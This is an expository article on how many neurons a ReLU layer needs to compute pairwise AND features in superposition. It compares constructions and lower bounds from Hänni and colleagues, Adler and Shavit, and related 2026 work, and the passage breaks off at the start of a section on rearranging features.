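# How many neurons are needed to compute Boolean features in superposition

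## What does it mean to compute more features than there are neurons?

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units called neurons that hold one number each. Researchers often find that a single neuron in a trained network responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, and the properties share neurons. Computation in superposition is the more demanding case in which a layer computes new properties from old ones, and the new properties outnumber its neurons. The question is how few neurons a layer needs to do this.

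An upper limit on how many features a layer of a given size can compute would help interpretability researchers estimate roughly how many there are to find. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites a team that had identified about twelve million interpretable features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and still thought it was orders of magnitude short of finding them all.

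A feature is a yes-or-no property of the input, such as "this picture contains a cat", and it is active when the answer is yes. The number of features coming into a layer is m, and the number going out is m'. The width d is the number of neurons in the layer. The sparsity s is the largest number of features that are active on any one input, and the results in this area depend on s being small. Each neuron in a ReLU layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias to get a number z, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and 0 if it is not.

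### Storing features is cheap

Suppose a layer of d neurons only has to store features. A code assigns each feature a direction, which is a list of d numbers, and the layer's state is the sum of the active features' directions. To read a feature back, we take a weighted sum of the d neuron values.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a small example that fits three features into two neurons, whose values may be negative. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1 in a plane, and the three arrows are 120 degrees apart. The two neurons' values form the state, a vector in the same plane, and the reading of feature 1 is how far the state points along arrow 1. If only feature 1 is active, the reading is correctly 1. If only feature 2 is active, the reading should be 0 but is −1/2, because arrows 1 and 2 are not at right angles. Interference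 is this error in reading one feature, caused by other active features whose codes overlap with its own.

When features 1 and 2 are both active, the readouts are 1/2 for each of them and −1 for feature 3. So as long as at most two features are active, a cut-off at 1/4 gives the right answer for all three. The code works only because of sparsity, since with all three active the arrows cancel and the state is zero, just as it is when none are active.

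Many more features fit when there are more neurons. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) goes through the standard argument. Each of the m features gets a random direction with d entries, each +1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap between two such directions exceeds a given size μ with probability at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so once d exceeds 4·ln(m)/μ², some choice of directions keeps every overlap below μ. With s features active, the interference on any reading then stays below sμ.

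With s = 2 and μ = 1/4, interference stays below 1/2, so a cut-off at 1/2 never fails. The formula then gives about 900 neurons for a million features and about 1,800 for a trillion. The number of dimensions needed to store m' sparse features thus grows only roughly in proportion to log m'. People usually trace this fact to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that many points can be mapped into few dimensions while roughly preserving the distances between them.

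### Computing new ones is a different problem

The storage argument takes the m' values as known and shows that a short vector can hold them. A layer that computes these values starts with a vector holding the inputs and must turn it into the right output vector using d neurons, each of which takes one weighted sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The argument about random directions doesn't show that d neurons are enough. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, similarly notes that a code that preserves sparse inputs does not by itself compute even their pairwise ANDs.

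The standard test problem is to compute the AND of two features, which is active exactly when both of them are. In a January 2024 forum post, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni posed the question in roughly its present form, asking how few neurons a single ReLU layer needs to compute the AND of every pair of features. Their motivating example is a vision model that recognises a car from "wheels at the bottom of the image" AND "windows at the top". They also chose AND because any yes-or-no function is a weighted sum of ANDs of various sizes. For instance, the exclusive or of x and y is x + y − 2·(x AND y).

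A weighted sum of x and y cannot compute their AND, even with a constant added. Any such sum f satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0), whereas for AND the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. The sizes of f's errors on the four inputs must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of the four values is wrong by 1/4 or more.

One ReLU neuron removes the error. The neuron ReLU(x + y − 1) outputs 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise. So the obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, or m(m − 1)/2 neurons for m features. For 1,000 features, that is 499,500 neurons.

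This solution does not use superposition, since each neuron computes only one AND. It is also very wasteful on sparse inputs. If five features are active, exactly ten of the ANDs are true, and the other 499,490 neurons output zero. Superposition would use that idle capacity by having each neuron help compute the ANDs of many pairs. This again causes interference, since a neuron shared by many pairs sometimes fires for the wrong one.

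### Which ANDs?

There are two versions of the task, and they are easy to run together.

The universal AND problem, which comes from the forum post, is to compute the AND of all m(m − 1)/2 pairs of inputs. For a given m this is one fixed function, so the weights need to be designed only once.

The chosen-pairs AND, which Adler and Shavit call 2-AND, is a family of functions, one for each ordered list of m' pairs of input features. For a given list, the network has to compute the ANDs of those pairs in that order. With three input features and two outputs there are six lists, because there are three pairs to choose from for the first output and two for the second. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the number of lists has about 5,700 digits. A single architecture has to be able to handle any of these lists by changing only its weights, so the weights have to encode which list it is.

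Computing chosen pairs is arguably closer to what a real network does, because a real network presumably needs only some combinations of its features. The universal task has more outputs, but it doesn't require encoding a choice of pairs, which turns out to take many neurons.

### What counts as a right answer?

In August 2024 Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, now including Lawrence Chan, turned the first part of the post into a paper with formal theorems, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. It uses what can be called a linear readout with error ε, which is a weighted sum of neuron values that lies within ε of the feature's true value, 0 or 1, on every allowed input. Adler and Shavit instead use a thresholded readout, a weighted sum followed by a cut-off, in their case at 1/2. This readout returns exactly 0 or 1 if the interference is small enough.

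When features outnumber neurons, a linear readout can never be exact for all of them. Borobia and colleagues give the textbook bound. If each readout is scaled so that its own feature reads 1, the average squared overlap for m features in d neurons is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). For three features in two neurons this is 1/4, which the three arrows achieve, so no other arrangement in the plane has a lower average. A cut-off can still give perfect answers, as it did for the three arrows.

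Adding a cut-off at 1/2 makes any linear readout with ε below 1/2 exact. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that exact answers require extra neurons. The type of readout cannot on its own explain why published bounds differ.

A small ε lets later layers compute with the outputs. If a later neuron adds up ten outputs that are each off by 0.1, the total can be off by 1, which is as large as the signal. Hänni and colleagues also show that the existence of a cut-off is not enough. They describe two features where a cut-off separates each one perfectly, but no single ReLU layer can make their AND separable. This is because inputs with opposite answers can lie arbitrarily close together, and a layer can increase the distance between them only by a limited factor.

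The number of neurons needed also depends on which units are counted. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) store m features in a random code and read every pairwise AND directly from the stored vector. For each pair, they add the two features' readings, which gives roughly 0, 1 or 2, and compare the sum with 3/2. Each pair has its own threshold unit, but the width d includes only the stored vector. For 1,000 features, this leaves out 499,500 threshold units, so the width comes out as a small multiple of s·log m.

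Even that multiple depends on the definition of success. For random inputs, and with log s much smaller than log m, it is 16 if the expected number of wrong outputs must go to zero, and 8 if the probability that all outputs are right must approach 1. The first condition is stricter because a rare bad input can produce many errors at once. Choosing the best cut-off lowers these figures to 4 and 2.

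### Upper bounds, lower bounds and an apparent contradiction

An upper bound on the number of neurons needed comes from constructing weights that compute the features with that many neurons, which shows that the true minimum is no larger. A lower bound is a proof that no choice of weights computes them with fewer. The bounds are tight if they agree, at least up to a stated factor.

For storing features, the known upper and lower bounds nearly match. Garg and colleagues use random directions to show that about s²·log m neurons are enough for a fixed error, and they prove that about (s²/log s)·log(m/s) are necessary. For yes-or-no features, the lower bound also holds with a thresholded readout. When m is much larger than s, the two bounds differ by little more than a factor of log s. However, a decoder that can run an optimisation procedure instead of taking a weighted sum needs only about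 s·log(m/s) neurons.

Results about computation are usually cruder and use Õ notation. A width of Õ(√m) grows no faster than √m, ignoring constants and powers of log m. The notation is convenient for comparing growth rates but can be badly misleading about actual sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that one of the 2024 constructions has a factor of log⁸ m, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

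With these definitions we can make sense of two results that seem to contradict each other. Hänni and colleagues compute the universal AND with Õ(√m) neurons, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition. Adler and Shavit prove that the chosen-pairs AND needs at least about √m' neurons. In the universal task m' is about m²/2, so the lower bound appears to be about 0.7·m, which for large m is far more than the upper bound of Õ(√m).

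Both are correct, because the lower bound is about the whole family of lists and the construction is for one fixed function. One could object that a universal AND network already contains every pair, so that it solves the chosen-pairs task as well: just read off the pairs on the list. But then the weights of the readout contain the list, and the width d does not count them. Adler and Shavit give a related explanation for the original forum post, whose basic algorithm also does better than their bound. That algorithm keeps inputs and outputs out of superposition and compresses only the neurons in between, which in effect leaves room for many more weights than a d-by-d layer has. (The post also has a modified version for inputs in superposition, but that one cannot compute every AND once the features become too numerous.)

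The forum post and the August paper present constructions, so they give only upper bounds on the number of neurons needed. An appendix to the paper suggests, without proof, that a layer can store and compute with around d² features, and calls this "the information-theoretic limit". Adler and Shavit published the first proved lower bound in September 2024.

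## How many neurons do the constructions of Hänni and colleagues need?

The number of neurons depends on how the features reach the layer. In the easiest case, each of the m features has its own input, and only the neurons are in superposition. For this case, Theorem 1 of Hänni and colleagues gives a universal AND layer that computes about m²/2 ANDs with a width that grows only like a power of log m.

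### Random subsets of the inputs

Each neuron connects to each feature with probability p. Every connection has a weight of 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron therefore outputs one less than the number of active features it connects to, or 0 if none are active. We read the AND of features k and l by averaging the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both.

Suppose that d = 20,000 and p = 1/10. Feature k then connects to about 2,000 neurons, and about 200 of them also connect to l. If k and l are the only active features, all 200 neurons output 1 and the average is 1, as it should be. If k and some third feature are active but l is not, about 20 of the 200 neurons connect to the third feature and output 1, so the average is about 0.1 when it should be 0. If neither k nor l is active, a neuron fires only when it connects to two other active features. When two other features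 are active, the error is about 0.01.

So each extra active feature causes an error of up to about p. A smaller p would reduce the error but leave fewer neurons to average over, because only about p²d neurons connect to both features of a pair. If the average needs N neurons, p cannot go below √(N/d), so the error falls as 1/√d. Hänni and colleagues choose p = log²m/√d, which leaves about log⁴m neurons per pair, enough to make it very unlikely that any pair gets far too few. For fixed s they bound the error by about log⁴m/√d, so about log⁸m/ε² neurons bring it below ε.

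With this p, the error does not keep falling as d grows. Once d is well above log¹²m, most triples of features share no neuron, but a few still do, and a single shared neuron causes an error of 1/log⁴m. For a fixed ε and large m, this error is below ε.

The formula is nearly useless at realistic sizes, because log⁸m is about 25 billion for a million features. With ε = 1/4, it gives a width of 4 × 10¹¹, hardly less than the 5 × 10¹¹ neurons needed to give every pair of features its own neuron. But the construction itself needs far fewer neurons than the formula gives. An independent calculation adds up the failure probabilities of all possible cases for p = 1/10 and at most three active features. It finds that 20,000 neurons are enough for 1,000 features, and about 37,000 for a million, to keep every error below 1/2 in more than 99% of random draws.

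### Random weights also work

The subsets don't need to be designed. In Theorem 3, the weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero, roughly as in a network before training, and the biases are zero. The readout for k AND l gives a neuron a positive coefficient if its weights from k and l have the same sign, and a negative one otherwise.

If l is inactive, its weights don't affect any neuron's output, but they still determine which neurons the readout adds and which it subtracts. The positive and negative terms therefore cancel on average. If both features are active, weights with the same sign add up and weights with opposite signs partly cancel. With only these two features active and weights of standard deviation 1, the same-sign neurons output 0.80 on average and the others 0.33. The readout scales this difference to 1, and the random error again falls as 1/√d.

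However, the difference shrinks as more features become active, so a readout scaled for ten active features would give almost 3 on an input where only k and l are active. The fuller version in the appendix assumes that all input vectors have nearly the same length. When they don't, it adds two layers to equalise the lengths.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) reports an experiment that fits this result. A small network trained on the universal AND had similar readouts even when its first layer was frozen at random values. Also training the first layer reduced the loss by only a constant factor. This is slightly awkward for interpretability because, as Hänni and colleagues point out, a researcher may find an AND in a network's neurons that the network never uses.

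### Three widths for inputs in superposition

In a deep network, the inputs of most layers are already in superposition because they are the outputs of earlier layers. The paper gives three widths for the universal AND in this case.

| Where in the paper | Weights | Width for m features |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | designed | Õ(m^(2/3)) |
| Theorem 2 | designed | Õ(√m/ε²) |
| Corollary 4 | random | any fixed power of m, however small |

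Theorem 2 reuses the random subsets. Its weights combine two steps, reading each feature from the stored vector and adding up the readings for each neuron's subset. This introduces error because readings of inactive features are not exactly zero, and every neuron adds up many of them.

The proof sketch leaves out the error count. The following one is an independent calculation, not the paper's, and it ignores logarithms and takes s to be small. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so each reading is off by about that much. A neuron connects to pm features, or about m/√d. The errors have random signs, so their sum is roughly the square root of their number times their size:

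√(m/√d) × 1/√d = √m/d^(3/4).

The signal has size 1, so the noise must stay well below 1. This requires m to be below about d^(3/2), or equivalently, d to be above about m^(2/3).

The count therefore supports the figure in the abstract. With the width in Theorem 2, m would be about d², and the noise on each neuron would be about d^(1/4). For d = 10,000, the noise would be ten times the signal, and averaging over the few neurons of a pair could not remove it. The original forum post gives the same limit, d^(3/2).

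The formal derivation in the appendix doesn't support a width of √m either. It treats the universal AND as a case of computing chosen pairs, and even a layer that could compute d² chosen pairs would need a width of about 0.7·m to cover every pair of features.

The count does not apply to Corollary 4 because its layer never reads the features one by one. Each neuron takes a random weighted sum of the stored vector's entries. That vector contains only the directions of the s active features, so the inactive ones add no noise. If exactly s features are active and m is at most some fixed power of d, as the corollary requires, Õ(√m) is a correct upper bound after all, though it is justified by the random weights and not by the construction in Theorem 2.

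### Several layers

A Boolean circuit consists of layers of simple gates, such as AND and OR, each of which takes one or two values from the layer before. Theorem 6 constructs a single neural layer that computes a shallow circuit. With a bias of −(n − 1), a neuron fires only if at least n features in its subset are active, so it can help compute ANDs of n features. An output can depend on up to 2^L inputs after L layers of gates, so the construction has a separate block of neurons for each size of AND from 2 to 2^L.

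The number of neurons needed grows quickly with n, the number of features in an AND. About pⁿd neurons connect to all n features, so p must be at least about 1/d^(1/n), and the error is again about p. By this count, an AND of eight features with an error of 0.1 needs around 10⁸ neurons, even ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper's Lemma 5 gives Õ(n/ε²) neurons for an error of ε, which looks too low for n above 2.

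Deep circuits need a different approach because errors build up. The appendix's bound for the random AND layer allows the error to grow by a factor of about √s per layer, where s is the number of active features. With four active features, the error could double at each layer, so an error of 0.01 could exceed 1/2 after six layers.

The construction in Theorem 8 therefore has an error-correction layer after every AND layer (Lemma 7; full version in Theorem 21). This layer reads the m features it needs from its input vector, each with some error, and writes them in a new code. The code assigns each feature a random set of about √(d/s) neurons, with a random sign, +1 or −1, for each neuron in the set. Each neuron adds up the signed readings of the features assigned to it.

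Without errors, each sum would be a whole number, usually 0, 1 or −1. The layer rounds each sum to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. If the noise on every neuron is below 1/3, rounding removes all of it. The remaining error comes only from active features that share neurons in the new code, and it is about √(s/d) no matter how large the incoming error was, so the network can be very deep. Theorem 8 allows any depth up to a fixed power of m, with two neural layers per circuit layer.

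### Where the exponent 3/2 comes from

Each feature connects to a given neuron with probability 1/√(sd), so a neuron adds up about m/√(sd) readings. For small s, each reading has an error of about 1/√d. The noise in the sum is again about √m/d^(3/4), and rounding works only while m is below about d^(3/2). With 10,000 neurons, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the limit is about 10⁶ features. At that limit, each neuron adds up 10,000 readings with errors of about 0.01 each, which gives a total noise of about 1.

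That is already too much noise for rounding, so the constants matter. The proof requires the noise to be below 1/3 on every neuron. For 1/3 to be five standard deviations, m has to be 225 times smaller, or about 4,400, which is less than the number of neurons. By this estimate, features outnumber neurons only when d is above about 50,000. Even this is optimistic, since the rounding function takes eight ReLUs per neuron.

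The full width in Theorem 8 also grows with the number of active features, s. It is Õ(m^(2/3)s²), so with s = 10 it is smaller than m only if m is more than a million.

A rough calculation, also not in the paper, suggests that giving each feature more or fewer than about √d neurons would not raise the limit on m. Suppose each feature has A neurons. If A is smaller than √d, a single shared neuron can cause an error of 1/A, and the noise stays below 1 only while m is less than about d·A. If A is larger than √d, the reading error stays near 1/√d, but each neuron adds up more readings, and the limit becomes d²/A. The limit is highest at A = √d, where both formulas give d^(3/2). This calculation assumes that every reading has the worst possible error at once. In a sparse code only a few readings do, so d^(3/2) is a limit of this proof and not necessarily of neural networks.

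### What if the errors are correlated?

All of these counts come from adding up errors as if their signs were random. A commenter on the original forum post objected that a network's directions are drawn once and then fixed, so the same inputs always produce the same errors. A neuron might connect to many features whose directions all overlap positively with those of the active features. The objection is stronger after a ReLU layer, because neuron outputs are never negative and so the codes for the computed ANDs tend to overlap positively. In the random-subset construction, for instance, if k and a third feature are active, the reading of k AND l is too high for nearly every l.

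If this were right, the construction would fail. When all the errors on a neuron have the same sign, their total is their number times their size, or about m/√d × 1/√d = m/d. This is below 1 only if m is less than d, and then there is no superposition.

The August paper contains a good answer, although it is not presented as one. Each connection in the error-correction layer gets a new random sign, independent of the incoming errors. Even if every incoming error is positive, about half of them enter a given neuron with a minus sign, so their total still grows only like the square root of their number. The proof assumes that the incoming errors are limited in size, but not that they are independent.

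When s is constant, some fixed choice of weights works for every set of s active features, because there are fewer than m^s such sets and the probability of failure on any given one falls faster than every power of m. If s grows as a power of m, there are too many inputs for this argument, and Theorem 8 guarantees correct answers only on all but a negligible fraction of them. The exceptions might still be common among the inputs a real network receives.

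Later work suggests that the commenter was right to worry. *Circuits in Superposition* extended the approach from single gates to many small networks inside a large one, but it has carried a correction since August 2025 because some of its mathematics was wrong. An earlier comment on the paper had reported that the noise was as calculated for one layer but grew too much from layer to layer.

The repaired version, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, needs noise suppression at every layer and also reshuffles which neurons each small network uses. Without the reshuffling, small networks that share neurons in one layer share them again in the next, and the errors become correlated and much larger. The authors noticed this only when they wrote the code. The largest errors first appear in the second layer, so the problem cannot be seen in single-layer experiments.

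*Rotations in Superposition* tests the repaired framework with hand-coded weights. The framework works if the small networks together have less than about 0.4% as many weights as the large one. They can then have more neurons in total than the large network only if each is less than 1/250 as wide, which is hard to achieve when the large network is small enough to run on a laptop. *Ping pong computation in superposition* avoids noise in the intermediate layers altogether, but its construction allows only one small network to be active at a time.

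So with fresh random signs and rounding, suitable weights do exist, which answers the objection mathematically, but training may not find anything similar. Hänni and colleagues cite one piece of evidence that it might, which they call weak. In the language model GPT-2 small, slightly changing the neuron values often has almost no effect on the output, as one would expect if later layers corrected small errors.

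Some proofs are also unfinished. The proofs in the main text are sketches, and one in the appendix turns into notes such as "check if this bound correct". The theorem on chosen pairs has a condition on the input error that cannot hold when the error has its usual size of 1/√d, probably because of a misprint.

### The distance to d²

Hänni and colleagues guess that the true capacity is about d² features, which is higher than any capacity they prove. They recommend that researchers searching for features in trained networks increase the number they look for with the square of the width. The guess is plausible because a layer with d inputs and d neurons has d² weights to specify what it computes.

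For d = 10,000 neurons, d^(3/2) allows 10⁶ features, while d² is 10⁸, a hundred times as many. The paper leaves open whether better constructions can close this gap or whether the true limit is lower than d². Adler and Shavit later proved a limit near d² for chosen pairs. Borobia and colleagues note that Adler and Shavit also came close to this limit by applying a cut-off after each stage.

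## How many neurons are unavoidable?

The number of features that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. In September 2024, Adler and Shavit gave the first proof that, for two families of tasks, the number of features it can compute does not grow exponentially. They proved this by counting how many different tasks a layer's weights can specify.

### Counting tasks

Suppose one architecture can perform every task in a family F, given the right weights for each. Written in binary, the weights form a string of bits. Different tasks need different strings, because the same weights always produce the same outputs. There are only 2^B strings of B bits, so the strings must have at least log₂|F| bits, where |F| is the number of tasks. If strings can differ in length, some tasks can have shorter ones, but fewer than one task in 1,000 can have a string more than ten bits shorter than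 log₂|F|.

For the chosen-pairs AND with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, specifying the list of pairs takes about 18,900 bits. The proof counts only lists that contain the same m' pairs in different orders, which gives m'! tasks and requires log₂(m'!) bits, or roughly m'·log₂ m'. The same count applies to permutations, where the layer only rearranges its m features in a given order. This involves no logic, so all the bits are needed to specify where each feature goes.

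The argument holds for any activation function and any wiring, whether or not the inputs and outputs are in superposition. It uses only inputs with at most two active features, so it gives no higher bound when s is larger.

With no limit on s, a layer probably needs far more neurons. Adler and Shavit credit the complexity theorist Ryan Williams with observing that a single layer that computed chosen pairs on arbitrary inputs with far fewer than m'/log m' neurons would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. This conjecture is a standard assumption about how fast a computer can find two binary vectors with no active entry in common. If it holds, superposition without sparsity reduces the number of neurons in a single layer by at most about a factor of log m'.

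### From bits to neurons

A layer with d inputs and d neurons has d² weights. With L such layers and b bits per weight, the weights hold L·b·d² bits, which gives

d ≥ √(log₂|F| / (L·b)).

If L and b are constants, d must be at least of order √(m'·log m'). Equivalently, d neurons can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features. Adler and Shavit give both forms in the version listed at ICLR 2026.

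Specifying a permutation of a million features takes log₂(10⁶!), or about 1.85 × 10⁷, bits. A single layer that permutes them therefore needs about 4,300 neurons with 1-bit weights, or 1,500 with 8-bit weights. For a trillion features, these figures rise to 6.2 million and 2.2 million. Storing a trillion features with two active at a time takes only about 1,800 neurons.

Hänni and colleagues guess that the number of features is about d², which would be 100 million for d = 10,000. By the counting bound, a single layer with 8-bit weights can permute at most about 34 million features.

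The bound depends on assumptions about depth and precision. A network with a hundred layers has a hundred times as many weights as a single layer of the same width, so the minimum width is ten times smaller. If weights could have unlimited precision, a single weight could contain the whole list in its digits, and counting would give no bound on neurons. But real networks use a fixed and fairly small number of bits per weight, so constant precision is a reasonable assumption.

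### Does this limit a trained network?

The bound is about a whole family of functions, while a trained network computes only one. Adler and Shavit reply to this objection that the bound applies to the architecture before training, which must be able to become many different networks. This is true, but it means that d²/log d is not a strict limit on the number of features in any particular model. Almost all lists of pairs need long descriptions, but a list with a regular pattern may have a short one, and nobody knows how regular the features of real networks are.

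Adler and Shavit also suggest a way to extend the argument to language models. Suppose we shuffle the words of a training text in different ways, and sufficiently different shuffles always lead to clearly different models. The weights would then need on the order of r·log r bits for a text of r words. Adler and Shavit don't prove the premise, and it seems to fail at realistic sizes. For a trillion words, the weights would need about 4 × 10¹³ bits, or 2.4 trillion weights of 16 bits each. Developers routinely train much smaller models on more than a trillion words, so the different shuffles cannot all lead to clearly different models.

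### Allowing errors

Real networks make mistakes, but a similar argument applies when the network only has to be right on a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs. One string can then serve two tasks only if they differ on at most a fraction 2ε of the inputs, because the network's answers can differ from each task on at most a fraction ε. So we choose tasks that all differ from one another on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs, like the codewords of an error-correcting code, and each of these tasks still needs its own string.

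For permutations, Adler and Shavit show that one can select at least ((1 − 2ε)m)! tasks in this way. With a million features and 1-bit weights, allowing errors on 10% of inputs lowers the minimum only from 4,300 to 3,800 neurons, and allowing errors on 40% lowers it to 1,800. Errors that vary randomly from run to run don't lower the bound if each answer is right more than half the time, because we could repeat the computation and take the most common answer.

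However, the bound depends on which inputs we use to measure errors. With 1,000 input features and 1,000 chosen pairs, 499,500 inputs activate exactly two features, and only 1,000 of those should activate an output. A network that always outputs zero is right on the other 99.8%. The proof therefore measures errors only on the m' inputs that each activate one of the chosen pairs. As Shi and colleagues point out, the bound does not cover a network that merely has a low error rate over all two-feature inputs.

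### Leaving the order free

The bound is weaker if the network may output the ANDs in any order. With 10,000 inputs and a million outputs, an ordered list of the ANDs takes about 25.6 million bits to specify, of which 18.5 million specify only the order.

If the order of the pairs doesn't matter, we count sets of pairs instead of lists. Specifying a set of m' pairs out of the N = m(m − 1)/2 available takes at least m'·log₂(N/m') bits. This is still of order m'·log m when m' is smaller than N by some power of m, but only of order m' when m' is, say, a third of N. If errors are also allowed on just under one input in eight, Adler and Shavit prove only that the number of bits is at least of order m'. Their proof gives a lower bound of about 0.18 bits per output. For a million outputs and 1-bit weights, that means at least about 420 neurons, compared with 3,700 for the ordered task with the same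 error rate.

The unordered task is arguably closer to what happens in training, since a network can represent any AND with any direction as long as later layers read it accordingly. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their sharpest results may overstate how many neurons are needed when order doesn't matter.

### Why the universal AND escapes

The universal AND is a single function, so |F| = 1 and log₂|F| = 0. Counting gives no lower bound for it.

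A million features have about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. A network that could output the ANDs of all these pairs in any requested order would need about 1.9 × 10¹³ bits, or 4.3 million neurons in a single layer with 1-bit weights. Yet the random-subset construction computes the same ANDs with about 37,000 neurons, at least when no more than three features are active. Changing the order of its outputs only requires rearranging the readout, which is not counted and has about 2 × 10¹⁶ coefficients, one for each combination of neuron and feature pair.

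Adler and Shavit's explanation is that the original forum post keeps its inputs and outputs out of superposition. This explains why the step from bits to neurons fails, because the last matrix has m' rows instead of d when the outputs are not in superposition. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because their bound on the number of bits holds either way.

The inputs matter much less. In the example, the connections from a million separate inputs to 37,000 neurons hold only about 1/500 of the required bits. Hänni and colleagues' random-weight layer also computes the universal AND with very few neurons when its inputs are in superposition, so compressing the inputs doesn't make the bound apply to the task.

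Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that a fair comparison must count the resources used for encoding and readout. For example, the network trained on the universal AND in *Compressed Computation* stays far from the counting limit because the experiment restricts only the number of neurons and leaves plenty of parameters.

### A limit from interference

A lower bound for the universal AND needs a different argument, possibly one based on interference. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; also titled *The Ball and the Box*) calculates how wide a stored vector must be for simple threshold units to read every pairwise AND from it. These width thresholds are sharp, meaning that for large s and m the readout almost certainly works slightly above them and fails slightly below.

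In this model, the d entries of each feature's direction come from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, and the s active features are a random set. Each pair's threshold unit compares the sum of its two readings with a cut-off, such as 3/2. The width d is again the width of the stored vector only.

The required width is a constant times s·log m, with natural logarithms. The constant depends on the cut-off and on the definition of success:

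| Requirement | Cut-off | Constant if log s is much smaller than log m | Constant if m = s⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| expected number of errors goes to 0 | 3/2 | 16 | 20 |
| probability of no errors goes to 1 | 3/2 | 8 | 18 |
| expected number of errors goes to 0 | best | 4 | 13.3 |
| probability of no errors goes to 1 | best | 2 | 12.5 |

The 16 comes from the pairs with exactly one active feature. The two readings in such a pair should sum to 1, so a unit fails if the noise exceeds 1/2. Each reading has noise of about √(s/d), so their sum has noise of about √(2s/d), and the probability of an error is roughly e^(−d/(16s)). There are about s·m such pairs, so the expected number of errors is about s·m·e^(−d/(16s)). This becomes small once d exceeds 16·s·log(sm), which is close to 16·s·log m if log s is much smaller than log m.

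This calculation counts every pair as a separate opportunity for error, but the s·m sums reuse the same m readings. For these pairs, there are no errors at all if the largest active reading plus the largest inactive reading stays below 3/2. The largest of m noise terms is about √(2·log m) times their typical size. When s is small enough for the active readings to matter little, the condition is

√(s/d) · √(2·log m) < 1/2,

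which gives d > 8·s·log m.

If the constant is between 8 and 16, nearly every draw of directions and inputs is free of errors, yet the expected number of errors goes to infinity. A few rare draws account for most of this expected number. In these draws, one active feature has a reading so far above its correct value that its sums with a huge number of inactive features exceed the cut-off.

Raising the cut-off helps because false positives are the main risk. Only s(s − 1)/2 ANDs are true, so extreme noise is less likely among them and the cut-off can move closer to 2. In the limit, the noise needed to cause a false positive doubles from 1/2 to 1. The required width is inversely proportional to the square of this margin, so it falls by a factor of four.

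The last column of the table follows from the paper's general formulas and suggests that one shouldn't take the constants 16, 8, 4 and 2 too literally. Even when m = s⁴, the choice of success criterion changes the width by only about 10%. When log m is close to log s, all four constants are 32.

### What the simulations found

Li and colleagues simulated the readings from their exact joint distribution without constructing any directions, so they could test dictionaries much too large to store. In one test, 1,024 features were active out of 1,024⁴, or about 10¹², and the stored vector had 369,072 entries. Only 2 of 4,096 draws were free of errors with a cut-off of 3/2, compared with 3,984 with an adjusted cut-off.

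The cut-off rises only slightly, from 1.5 to about 1.6. By an independent estimate, the largest inactive reading at this width is typically about 0.37 and the largest active one about 1.16. Their sum is 1.53, just above the original cut-off. The lowest sum for a true AND is about 1.67, so a cut-off of 1.6 separates the two sums.

In another test, the two success criteria gave different results. With 1,024⁶⁴ features, all 4,096 draws were free of errors, although the expected number of errors per draw was 2.8 × 10¹⁹. But no network will have anything like 10¹⁹² features. With 1,024⁴ features and the same width relative to the threshold, the expected number of errors was below 0.001.

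Average accuracy is a much weaker requirement than either criterion. The share of wrong outputs goes to zero whenever d grows faster than s, no matter how large m is. With 273,387 entries in the stored vector and the adjusted cut-off, about 85% of draws contained at least one error, but the expected share of wrong outputs was 7 × 10⁻²². Training usually minimises an average loss, so it may never require the widths in the table.

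### Which readouts do the thresholds rule out?

The constant 4 is a lower limit for any readout in which each unit's weights and cut-off depend only on the directions of its two features. The constant 2 is a lower limit only for readouts that apply the same rule to every pair, but it holds even if we choose the rule after seeing the readings. It is an open problem whether separate rules for each pair could avoid all errors at a smaller width.

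Neither limit applies to a readout that works in several steps. Such a readout could first decide whether each feature is active and then compute the ANDs exactly. For m = s⁴, this takes a width of about 18·s·log s, while reading the ANDs directly takes 50·s·log s. A network with more than one layer might therefore need much less width than the thresholds for direct readout.

Other requirements raise the width. The standard readout with a cut-off of 3/2 needs a width of order s²·log m if it must work for every set of s active features, including the worst set for the given directions. Storing the ANDs for the next layer also takes many dimensions, because up to s(s − 1)/2 of them are active at once. About 8·s²·log m dimensions are enough to store them with random directions and a cut-off of 1/2.

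The thresholds also assume a random code. Li and colleagues show that a specially designed code needs only 2s numbers, however many features there are. If the features are numbered from 1 to m, and p(y) is the product of (y − l)² over all active features l, then p(i) is 0 if feature i is active and at least 1 otherwise. So p(i) + p(j) is below 1/2 exactly when features i and j are both active. This sum is a weighted sum of the coefficients of p plus a constant, so a single threshold unit can compute the AND of the two features. The code is impractical, though. With a million features and ten active, it stores 20 numbers, but these can be as large as 10¹²⁰, and the readout has to distinguish 0 from 1 after adding and subtracting terms of that size.

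## Can a network get close to the lower bound?

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to their own lower bound. If no more than two features are active, it computes the ANDs of any m' chosen pairs in a constant number of layers, each with at most a constant times √m'·log m' neurons. The counting bound is of order √(m'·log m'), so ignoring constants, the two differ by a factor of √(log m'), which is about 3.7 for a million outputs. The weights use a constant number of bits each on average, so the construction does not rely on very precise weights to avoid the counting bound.

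The abstract of the revised paper gives √(m'·log m') for the construction as well, which would make the bounds match. This seems to be a slip, because the body and theorems give √m'·log m'. The abstract's own parameter count, m'·log² m', is also the square of √m'·log m'.

### Rearranging features

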